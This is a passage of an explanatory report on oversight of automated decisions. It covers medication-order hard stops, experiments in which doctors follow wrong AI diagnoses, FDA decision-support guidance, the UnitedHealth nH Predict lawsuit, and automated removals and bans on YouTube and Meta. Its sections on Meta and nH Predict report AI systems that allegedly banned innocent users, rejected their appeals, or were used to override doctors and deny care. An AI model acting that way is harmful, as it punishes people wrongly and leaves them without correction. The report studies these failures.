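Some errors don't need a block if the software makes the right choice easier. ISMP recommends that ordering systems default to a weekly schedule for methotrexate, so that a doctor has to choose daily dosing deliberately. The hard stop then interrupts only the few doctors who order it daily.

Another proposal is a catastrophic dose limit, a ceiling so high that no patient should exceed it. It would stop a massive overdose even if nobody had entered the patient's weight, though it wouldn't ensure the right dose. In one of ISMP's cases, staff set a pump to give a two-month-old an hourly dose of a powerful opioid every minute, which is 60 times too fast. The baby's blood pressure fell but recovered. A limit could catch an error of that size without interfering with ordinary disagreements about doses.

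Pharmacies can also add a check when they hand over the drug. The American Pharmacists Association's *Targeted medication safety best practices for community pharmacy* describes a stop in the sales register that holds a methotrexate prescription until a pharmacist has reviewed it with the patient or a relative. PSQH's *Call to Action* describes a patient who had no questions and so received no counselling, took methotrexate daily as the label directed, and died less than a month later. A stop at the register would have required counselling and delayed the sale by a few minutes.

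ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023) advises hospitals to include doctors and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops, to make workarounds less likely. These clinicians are also best placed to think of patients who need an exception.

The Philadelphia delays suggest a further safeguard of sending every blocked order straight to a pharmacist, who would call the doctor if nobody had changed or released it within a set time. This would keep the block but remove its most dangerous feature, that an order could be lost because someone got distracted. A hospital would have enough pharmacists to make these calls, including at night, only if it kept hard stops rare.

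## Clinical advice that people follow when it is wrong

Doctors dismiss most prescribing alerts, but they often accept a wrong diagnosis when an AI suggests it. People who call medical AI safe usually argue that it only advises and a qualified person decides. Several recent experiments tested this by showing doctors wrong advice and recording what they did. Most used vignettes, which are short descriptions of patients, so no patient was harmed when the advice misled a doctor.

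### How much wrong advice lowers accuracy

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who had the original recommendations. Their top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other doctors.

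These averages understate the effect, because half of the recommendations in the second group were unaltered. If those doctors did as well as the other group on cases with unaltered recommendations, they named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. But the trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how well these doctors would have done alone.

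In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each needs a different drug, and a patient can have several causes at once. A machine-learning model estimated the likelihood of each cause from the patient's chest X-ray, laboratory results and other data. Clinicians decided whether to give each drug, so random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The main analysis covers a set of predictions that were nearly all wrong. On those, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time after seeing the prediction.

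In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) let the AI's errors arise naturally, whereas the researchers in both earlier experiments controlled how often doctors met wrong advice. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease. They first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that looks up and cites medical texts, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

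Despite that overall gain, the doctors did worse on the questions CORA got wrong. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5%), a figure derived from the published counts. The doctors had answered 48 of those 92 correctly on their own, but only 31 after seeing CORA's answer. In the other 644, their correct answers rose from 473 to 577.

| Experiment | Participants and task | Accuracy without advice | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
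|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial in Pakistan | 44 doctors, diagnosis | – | 84.9% | 73.3% (half of the advice was wrong) |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 259 clinicians, treatment | 62% | – | 50% |
| Chanda and colleagues, CORA right | 46 doctors, skin disease | 73% | 90% | – |
| Chanda and colleagues, CORA wrong | The same 46 doctors | 52% | – | 34% |

*Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even for very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.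 The gap between each pair of figures includes the benefit of correct suggestions, so it overstates the harm from wrong ones.

Part of this may be ordinary deference to advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises a 2021 experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Accuracy fell under both labels, so telling doctors that a recommendation came from a computer may not make them check it more carefully.

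A hospital that looks only at average results could also miss harm to its best doctors' performance. Roy and colleagues cite a study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers detected by 1.6 percentage points among the weakest readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best.

These figures don't measure harm per patient, which also depends on how often the advice is wrong. In a randomised trial of AI help for pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, about 2%, and counted 12 cases of harm from adopting its errors. So a model that is rarely wrong can do little damage in total, even if doctors follow a fair share of its mistakes.

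### Explanations, training and silence

Showing doctors why an AI reached its answer may not help them spot a bad one. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, recommendations from a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Explanations may also add little to good advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction and to 88.5% when the software also highlighted the areas behind the prediction, a further gain too small to distinguish from chance.

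Language models can give reasons in words, which might work better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, while the other two formats brought no clear improvement. The researchers concluded that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find the model's errors.

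Their own figures only partly support that conclusion. The table converts them into the share of GPT-4's diagnoses that radiologists did not adopt. The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| What radiologists saw | Correct diagnoses rejected | Wrong diagnoses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 10–19% | 69–75% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 12–25% | 20–37% |
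| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 6–9% | 70% |

Radiologists caught wrong answers much more often with step-by-step reasoning than with the list of five, but no more often than with a bare diagnosis. They did reject fewer correct answers with step-by-step reasoning than with the bare diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where the three formats were equally right or wrong, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer statistically significant.

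*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. With a richer display of the advice, participants followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). They trusted the advice more but were no better at telling good advice from bad. Out of 1,000 pieces of advice, they would follow 72 more correct ones and 21 more wrong ones with the richer display. That is an improvement unless following wrong advice is more than about 3.4 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice.

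The evidence on training is more limited. Wrong advice still misled the doctors in the trial in Pakistan, although all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have reduced the problem without eliminating it.

Another approach is to hide advice that is likely to be wrong. In a 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, some clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of a doubtful score. This recovered part of the lost accuracy but made clinicians significantly more likely to leave a condition untreated. They may have taken the missing score as a hint that the patient didn't have the condition, although the researchers had told them not to infer anything from it. For these patients, undertreatment may be worse than overtreatment. The experiment also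 used the true diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, whereas a real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

### Correct advice that doctors reject

A doctor who responds to these errors by distrusting AI will make the opposite mistake of ignoring advice that is right. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested a model that checks children's X-rays for a dangerous folding of the bowel. The model detected 81.7% of the cases. Three radiologists detected 49.7% on their own and 47.6% with the model's help, so the help did not improve their detection even though the model was far better at it than they were.

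With the tool, the radiologists correctly cleared 93% of the children without the condition, compared with 77.1% on their own and 81.7% for the model alone. Whether it would be better to act on every warning depends partly on how common the condition is. If one child in ten had it, following the model every time would find about 34 more cases per 1,000 children and raise about 100 more false alarms. That is about three false alarms for each additional case, which would probably be acceptable if a false alarm led to an ultrasound scan, but not if it led to an operation.

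In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 US general physicians difficult cases of the kind that family doctors refer to specialists. The physicians wrote better plans for what to do next for the patient with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources. But the transcripts showed that they often left out appropriate steps that the model had recommended. They exchanged fewer than two messages per case with it on average, and some didn't use it at all.

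An AI system can endanger patients by leaving out a good recommendation. Wu and colleagues estimated that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of these cases. Following an AI system's plan exactly could do so in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and most of the severe errors were omissions. A doctor who checks only whether the AI's suggestions are dangerous will not notice that an essential test is missing.

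Researchers call the habit of rejecting automated advice "algorithm aversion." Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. This is compatible with the experiments on automation bias, because the same doctor can reject some correct advice and follow some wrong advice. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors were initially wrong on 171 occasions when CORA was right, and they kept a wrong answer on 61 of them.

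Doctors' objections can also be very informative. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* studied X-rays of children with brittle bones. When at least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI, the radiologists were right in 76 of 86 cases. Most of the AI's errors in these cases were missed fractures. This is good evidence for keeping a human veto, though five radiologists who agree are more reliable than the one who normally reads an X-ray.

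### AI alone, doctors alone and both together

Comparing doctors who use AI with the AI alone directly tests whether the doctors' power to reject its advice improves results. Doctors with AI usually score no higher than the AI alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the people or the AI alone, and the losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to do well where people alone were better than the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited by Medical Economics, found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

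Trials with language models mostly agree. *AI Consilium* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, even though GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial by the same group, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better than doctors without it, but not clearly better than GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) tested two orders, with either the doctor or the AI giving the first opinion. In both, doctors did better than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. In the study by Wu and colleagues, doctors with GPT-5.4 scored below the best language models alone.

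In the CORA study, CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 82.6% for doctors who had seen its answer. If the doctors had been required to accept every answer, they would have gained 67 correct answers and lost 31. On these questions, mandatory acceptance would do less harm as long as accepting a wrong answer was less than about 2.2 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. A wrong treatment can easily be more harmful than that, so CORA's higher score does not show that making its advice mandatory would be safer.

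Some results don't fit this pattern. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students using a language model made more accurate diagnoses than either the students or the model alone. Wu and colleagues calculated that their physicians would also have outperformed GPT-5.4 if they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, because the physicians and the model tended to overlook different things.

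Doctors also catch many errors when they know to look for them. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of a model's responses. The cardiologists usually identified these errors, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall when they used the model. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists who consulted a model changed their diagnosis in 128 of 500 cases, and 104 of the changes were correct.

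Nearly all these comparisons give the AI an advantage, because somebody has already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts, and the doctor and the AI work from the same text. A doctor at the bedside can notice that the patient looks much sicker than the notes suggest or has misunderstood a question, but a doctor reading a vignette can't. The studies are therefore strong evidence that doctors add little when they have only the information given to the AI, and much weaker evidence for letting an AI treat patients by itself.

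### How a staff target can make advice binding

The doctors in these experiments were free to disagree with the advice, but an employer can take that freedom away without changing the software. The best-known allegation that an employer did this concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of US public health insurance for older people.

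According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, internal documents reported on by the health news site STAT showed that managers had set a goal for clinical employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so allowing one more day would miss the target. If managers applied the target to an employee's average across many patients, the employee could give one patient five extra days only by cutting about five days from other patients' stays.

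A target like this leaves the prediction formally advisory but gives employees a reason to follow it even when they think it is wrong, which lowers both the catch rate and the wrongful rejection rate towards zero. For the patient, the output is close to mandatory, because the insurer stops paying before any appeal.

An insurer could have a legitimate reason to limit overrides, for example if staff often approved longer stays than patients needed. It would then need good evidence that the predictions were better than the staff's judgement, but the target makes that evidence harder to collect. If payment ends on the predicted day and the patient goes home, the prediction looks accurate even if the patient is still ill.

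The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that the company used the tool to wrongfully deny care and that it overrode doctors' decisions, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. A company spokesperson told Becker's that the lawsuit has no merit and that the tool is a guide to what care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions. The company says coverage depends on the government's criteria and the plan's terms.

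The court has not decided who is right. Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that in February 2025 it dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. These two claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its promises to members, so the plaintiffs could win without proving that the predictions were inaccurate. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* says they include records relevant to whether UnitedHealth designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement.

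In May, the US District Court, District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set new deadlines for gathering evidence and for requesting class-action status. The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance, and in August UnitedHealth asked to add a defence that relies on the rates filed with regulators. The plaintiffs replied in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026) that the request came more than a year too late. None of these orders establishes that the 1% target existed or that the tool caused a wrongful denial.

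### What the FDA expects a doctor to check

Since 2016, US law has excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, relying on the doctor's judgement instead of regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it revised on January 6 and reissued on January 29.

Software must meet four criteria to qualify for the exclusion. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026), it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis for the recommendations" (Haynes Boone, *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*), so that they need not rely primarily on them. The mammography tool and the respiratory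 failure model would both fail the first criterion because they use images. A text-based assistant such as CORA is closer to what the exclusion covers.

According to CITI Program, a research training organisation, the FDA recommends that developers disclose which patients the software is for, the data behind it, the results of clinical testing, its known limitations, and any missing or unusual inputs in the case at hand. The last item is probably the most useful to a doctor with a patient waiting, because a validation summary can show that the software is wrong, say, 5% of the time, but not whether it is wrong about this patient.

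The FDA recognises automation bias and thinks time pressure makes it worse. Software for urgent decisions generally fails the fourth criterion because the doctor has no time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency also considers how automated the software is, according to National Law Review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not defined which decisions count as time-critical. The guidance also leaves out tools for patients, who are less able than doctors to judge a medical argument.

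The experiments support the FDA's concern about urgency, but they give little reason to think the problem disappears when doctors have time. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case. The CORA study comes closest to testing the fourth criterion, because its doctors had to review the basis for CORA's answer before giving their final one. They read each passage that CORA cited, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and recorded whether it supported the answer.

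The review usually worked when the citations looked weak. In 25 decisions, a doctor had the right answer, CORA had a wrong one, and the doctor thought none of the cited passages supported CORA's answer. The doctor kept the right answer in 23 of them. In another 23 decisions, a doctor with the right answer thought at least one passage supported CORA's wrong one, and gave up the right answer in 15. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct, and the doctors did not reliably notice when this was the case.

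These numbers are small, and the direction of causation is uncertain. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have called a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Either way, the review did not protect them when they most needed it.

Letting doctors review the basis of a recommendation is useful, but it is poor evidence that they will catch errors. A developer could measure that by giving doctors cases in which some recommendations are wrong, each with the explanation or citations that the product normally shows, and reporting how many wrong and how many correct recommendations they reject. Chanda and colleagues similarly propose that studies of such tools report results separately for cases where the doctor and the system disagree and the system is wrong. Their own study, with 46 doctors and 736 decisions, produced only 48 cases in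 which the doctor was right and the system wrong, so a developer with an accurate product would have to deliberately add wrong answers to get a reliable figure.

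## Automatic removals and account bans on social media

A doctor can reject an AI's diagnosis before it affects the patient, but when software removes a post or bans an account, the user can only ask the company to reverse the decision afterwards. Much of this software uses machine learning, and it makes so many decisions that even a low error rate affects millions of people.

### From a score to a removal

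A social media company typically runs each new post through classifiers, machine-learning programs that score how likely a post is to break a particular rule. The company sets thresholds that determine what action each score triggers. The thresholds below are invented, and real systems are more complicated.

| Estimated chance that the post breaks a rule | Action | Kind of authority |
|---|---|---|
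| Below 50% | Leave the post up | None |
| 50–70% | Add a warning label | Advisory, because readers decide what to make of it |
| 70–85% | Demote the post, so that fewer people see it | Mandatory |
| 85–97% | Send the post to a reviewer | Advisory, because the reviewer decides |
| Above 97% | Remove the post | Mandatory |

The same classifier can therefore be advisory for one post and mandatory for another. If the company lowered the removal threshold to 90%, it would remove more posts, both harmful and harmless, without changing the classifier.

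Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) describes an AI system that usually leaves a post alone, demotes it or removes it. The system also selects posts for human review, based on how severe the suspected violation is, how likely it is and how fast the post is spreading. In the first half of 2025, Instagram removed 14.3 million posts and other items in the EU, 86% of them automatically.

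Before launching a new classifier, Meta runs it in a mode that only logs the decisions it would have made, and reviewers check those decisions against current posts. This measures the error rate before the classifier removes any posts. Virginia could have tested its speed limiters in a similar way.

### Ten million mistakes

Suppose people publish a billion harmless posts, and a classifier scores 1% of them above the removal threshold. If the software removes those posts without human review, it wrongly removes ten million, even though it correctly classifies 99% of the harmless posts.

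Most of the removals could be wrong. Suppose another ten million posts break the rules and the classifier removes 90% of them. That makes nine million correct removals and ten million false ones, so 53% of the removed posts were harmless. To reduce that share to 10% with the same nine million correct removals, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.1%.

According to Meta's own *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, and the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted. But people post hundreds of billions of items on the two services every quarter, and 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million. The true error rate could be well below 0.1%, and it includes mistakes by human reviewers.

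### Appeals as late overrides

A user whose post is removed usually can't restore it. Only the company can, so an appeal has to take the place of an override, but it comes after the removal.

The catch rate depends on what share of wrongly punished users appeal and what share of their appeals succeed. If 10% appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, the company corrects 8% of its errors, or 800,000 of the ten million. Users who never notice the removal, or who expect to lose, don't appeal.

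The harm from the delay depends on what the software removed. A holiday photo can be restored a week later with no loss, but an advertisement for a concert is useless once the concert is over. A shop that sells through its account loses customers every day the account stays banned.

### YouTube's removals in 2020

In spring 2020 the pandemic sent many of YouTube's reviewers home. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company chose to let software remove videos that nobody had reviewed, because removing only what its remaining reviewers had time to check would have left more harmful videos up.

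YouTube says that in a normal quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that software has flagged. So the reviewers had been catching these false alarms before they caused harm.

The table compares the last quarter before the change with the first full quarter after it. The removal figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and the appeal figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

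| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Creators were hardly more likely to appeal than before, although appeals were twice as likely to succeed. A company that tracked only the appeal rate would have missed the fall in accuracy.

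The extra 5.3 million removals came with about 120,000 extra reinstatements. The number of extra mistakes was probably far higher, because creators did not contest 97% of removals. People with a good case are also more likely to appeal, so appeal outcomes don't show that half of all removals were mistaken.

This is a messy natural experiment because the pandemic changed what people uploaded and YouTube put more staff on appeals. YouTube also deliberately accepted lower accuracy on child safety and violent extremism, and removals for extremism alone rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. No one published a count of the harmful views that the faster removals prevented, so the figures are much better evidence of the choice's drawbacks than of its benefits.

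Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that software was first to find 95% of the removed videos. A reviewer may have made the final decision to remove them, so the figure doesn't measure how many videos software removed by itself.

YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can lead to creators losing their channels, for videos that no person had reviewed. This limited the damage from a mistake to the loss of one video. Users of Meta's services were worse off in the same quarter. EFF, a digital rights group, found in Meta's figures that there were no appeals on Instagram and very few on Facebook.

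### The wrongful bans at Meta

A ban does much more harm than a removal, because the user loses contacts, photos and sometimes income. In 2025 tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them from Facebook or Instagram. More than 500 contacted the BBC, whose *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes several whom Meta had accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Woodrow's *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* (2025) covers similar cases in California. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) summarises later reporting by the New York Times.

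| User | Accusation | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dress-shop owner, Netherlands | Breaking account integrity rules | Meta restored the shop's account after a journalist asked | BBC |
| 21-year-old woman, Texas | Child sexual exploitation | Meta restored the account about seven hours after a journalist asked, without explanation | BBC |
| Former teacher, London | Child sexual exploitation | Meta apologised and restored the account after about two months, then banned him again | BBC |
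| Man with advanced lung cancer, Cheshire | Breaking cybersecurity rules | He lost access to his patient support groups for 12 days | BBC |
| Children's gym, California | Links to predatory behaviour | Meta restored the accounts and admitted the error after a TV station asked | Woodrow |
| Organiser of a Juneteenth group | Child exploitation material | Hackers had seized her accounts, and nothing worked until the newspaper stepped in | The Next Web |

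The same California broadcaster sent Meta a list of about 70 other disabled accounts but could not find out how many were restored, according to ABC7 News' *More Facebook, Instagram accounts falsely linked to predatory behavior restored*. RNZ's *Musician, Pacific leader, Northland grandmother* (2025) found dozens of similar cases in New Zealand, some of which Meta resolved only after journalists asked about them.

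These users could get decisions reversed only through a press office. This is a poor way to correct errors because it favours people with a good story and can handle only a tiny share of cases.

Meta has reversed some bans after journalists contacted it, and in some cases it has admitted it was wrong. So serious errors certainly happened. These cases can't show how common the errors were, because people who go to journalists are not a random sample and some of those who complain may have broken the rules.

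### What is known about the causes

The users mainly allege that AI bans people unfairly and then rejects their appeals. Meta would not comment on this to the BBC. The company acknowledged an error that had banned Facebook Groups in June 2025 but denied any wider problem.

A human approved at least one of the bans. The BBC understands that a moderator double-checked the London teacher's case in June and concluded that he had broken the rule. Meta apologised a month later. The moderator may have deferred to the software, as doctors often do to a wrong diagnosis, or may have made the same mistake independently.

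The woman in Texas wondered whether the software had reacted to a photo of her and a friend, both 21, in bikini tops. Her guess is reasonable, but Meta never told her which post caused the problem, so no one outside the company can check it.

Another theory is that a child-safety campaign led Meta to ban innocent people. BGR's *If You Were Banned From Instagram, AI Might Be To Blame* reports that, according to a South Korean politician, Meta's local office described a global crackdown. A crackdown could easily increase false bans if Meta lowered its thresholds for banning accounts, but no public evidence shows that it did. *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Meta changed its rules in July 2025 so that it could disable an account for liking or saving child abuse content. That change came too late to explain the bans in April and May.

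Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. The figure comes from Meta's data on removed content, and Meta does not link the bug to account bans.

### Letting AI decide the appeal

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would hand more enforcement to newer AI systems. In early tests, one of them caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The company promised that people would keep "a key role" in appeals against account bans.

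According to The Next Web, the same plan gives the appeals to AI. The outlet's main example is a couple in Portugal whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers. Meta accused them of fraud, rejected their appeal after a week, and told them it would delete all their information and they could not request another review. CP24's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (September 2026) describes a Toronto woman who said she could reach only chatbots. Giving people a key role evidently doesn't have to mean that a person reads each appeal.

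Meta defends its new tools by saying they make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations. It also told the New York Times that its older tools had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, those five cases are not evidence against the new tools.

The new tools may well be better at the first decision, but that doesn't mean they should also decide the appeal. Suppose human reviewers would wrongly ban 1,000 people and the AI wrongly bans only 870. If the same AI reviews the same evidence again, it will probably confirm nearly all 870 bans. A human reviewer who recognises 70% of those errors would leave only 261 wrongful bans, even though human reviewers make more mistakes on first decisions.

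Meta's 13% figure also doesn't show whether the new tools make fewer of the most harmful mistakes, such as wrongly calling someone a child abuser.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, ruled on an account ban for the first time in June 2026. The decision, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board agreed with Meta's decision to ban the account permanently.

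The more worrying error in this case was Meta's failure to act. It did not review either threat promptly. It looked at them only because the journalist knew people who worked there, and it missed them on the first review before finding them on the second. The account had nearly enough strikes to trigger an automatic ban. Meta had restricted it ten times, but each restriction blocked only live broadcasts and still allowed ordinary posts.

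The Board therefore wants penalties between a broadcasting restriction and a permanent ban, such as a read-only period in which the user can see Instagram but not post. This seems right to me, because a user flagged by mistake would be unable to post for a few weeks but would keep their photos and contacts. A read-only period would also let Meta act sooner against an account like this one.

More than 750 people sent in usable comments, mostly about their own bans. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation content, and some said it had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board calls these reports anecdotal, but it concludes that an appeal is not effective if it puts the same case through the same automated process. It asks companies to let users explain themselves in writing and to prioritise human review in borderline cases.

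Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles but no formal recommendations. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member McConnell points out that the Board still has no authority to take appeals from banned users, and adds that other large platforms have similar problems.

### Why platforms act before a person looks

Posts can spread faster than people can review them. People review every notice of illegal content that Instagram receives from EU users, and in the first half of 2025 the median time to act on one was 29 hours. A post with 1,000 views an hour would have 29,000 by then. Restoring a harmless post gives its author back most of what they lost, but removing a video of a killing doesn't help the thousands of people who have already watched it.

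Social media companies also act against too many accounts for a person to examine each one first. Meta (2026) reports action against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, or about 12 million a day.

The case for automatic removal is strongest for known images of child abuse. Matching software compares each upload with a stored list of images that the company has already identified as abuse, so it doesn't have to assess how old someone looks or whether a picture is sexual. A classifier has to assess both when it examines a new photo, and can mistake a family picture or two adults in swimwear for abuse.

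Matching can still go wrong. If a harmless image gets onto the list, the software will remove every copy of it, so Meta re-examines an entry when appeals or other signals look abnormal. A match also doesn't prove who uploaded the image. If hackers post abuse material from a stolen account, the software should remove the picture, but a permanent ban punishes the account's owner.

In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's services sent the US clearing house for abuse reports over 2 million reports of shared or re-shared abuse images and videos. At that volume, waiting for a reviewer would leave a great deal of abuse in circulation. But the urgent step is hiding the image, which the company can do immediately. It can also suspend the account, then have a person review the case before it makes the ban permanent or deletes anything.

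### Prompts and labels

For less dangerous posts, a platform can warn people and let them decide. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico tested this in a randomised experiment on Twitter, published in 2022 as *Reconsidering Tweets*. When software rated a draft tweet as offensive, Twitter prompted the user to reconsider before posting it. For every 100 prompts, users cancelled 9 tweets and revised 22. Users who got the prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than those who did not.

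Warning labels are aimed at readers. In a 2024 paper on fact-checkers' labels, Martel and Rand pooled experiments with about 14,000 Americans. The labels reduced belief in false headlines by 28% and willingness to share them by 25%. Among people who most distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were still 13% and 17%. These were survey experiments, so the effect in a real feed could be smaller.

Both measures do little harm when the software is wrong. If the classifier in the earlier example triggered a prompt instead of a removal, its ten million false positives would each delay someone by a few seconds. But 69 of every 100 prompted tweets went out unchanged, and a prompt will not stop a person who wants to threaten a journalist. Cutting sharing by 25% is useful for a false headline but far from enough for a video of child abuse.

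### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets platforms remove posts and ban accounts automatically. Its safeguards mostly apply afterwards.

Article 17, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* reproduces, requires a platform to give the user specific reasons, including the facts behind the decision, the rule it relies on, whether software was involved, and how to appeal. The European Commission publishes these reasons in a database. According to the BBC, none of the users it described learned which post had broken the rules, which seems to conflict with Article 17 in the Dutch shop owner's case.

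Article 20 gives users a free internal appeal. Platforms must decide these appeals under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means" (text from the law firm Hannes Snellman). Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal blog, argues that this may only require people to supervise the system, not to examine each complaint.

The weaker reading would save platforms a lot of work, though perhaps less than it seems. Instagram received 11.9 million appeals against account bans in the EU in the first half of 2025, or about 66,000 a day. At five minutes each, reading them all would take around 5,500 hours a day, or just under 700 eight-hour shifts. Meta had about 5,900 moderators for the EU in 2026, down from 7,700, according to Shopifreaks (2026). Having people read every appeal would therefore be expensive but possible, and Meta could reduce the load by first filtering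 out appeals from obvious fake accounts.

If the internal appeal fails, Article 21 lets the user go to an independent dispute body. The platform must cooperate in good faith but does not have to follow the body's decision.

### How often appeals succeed

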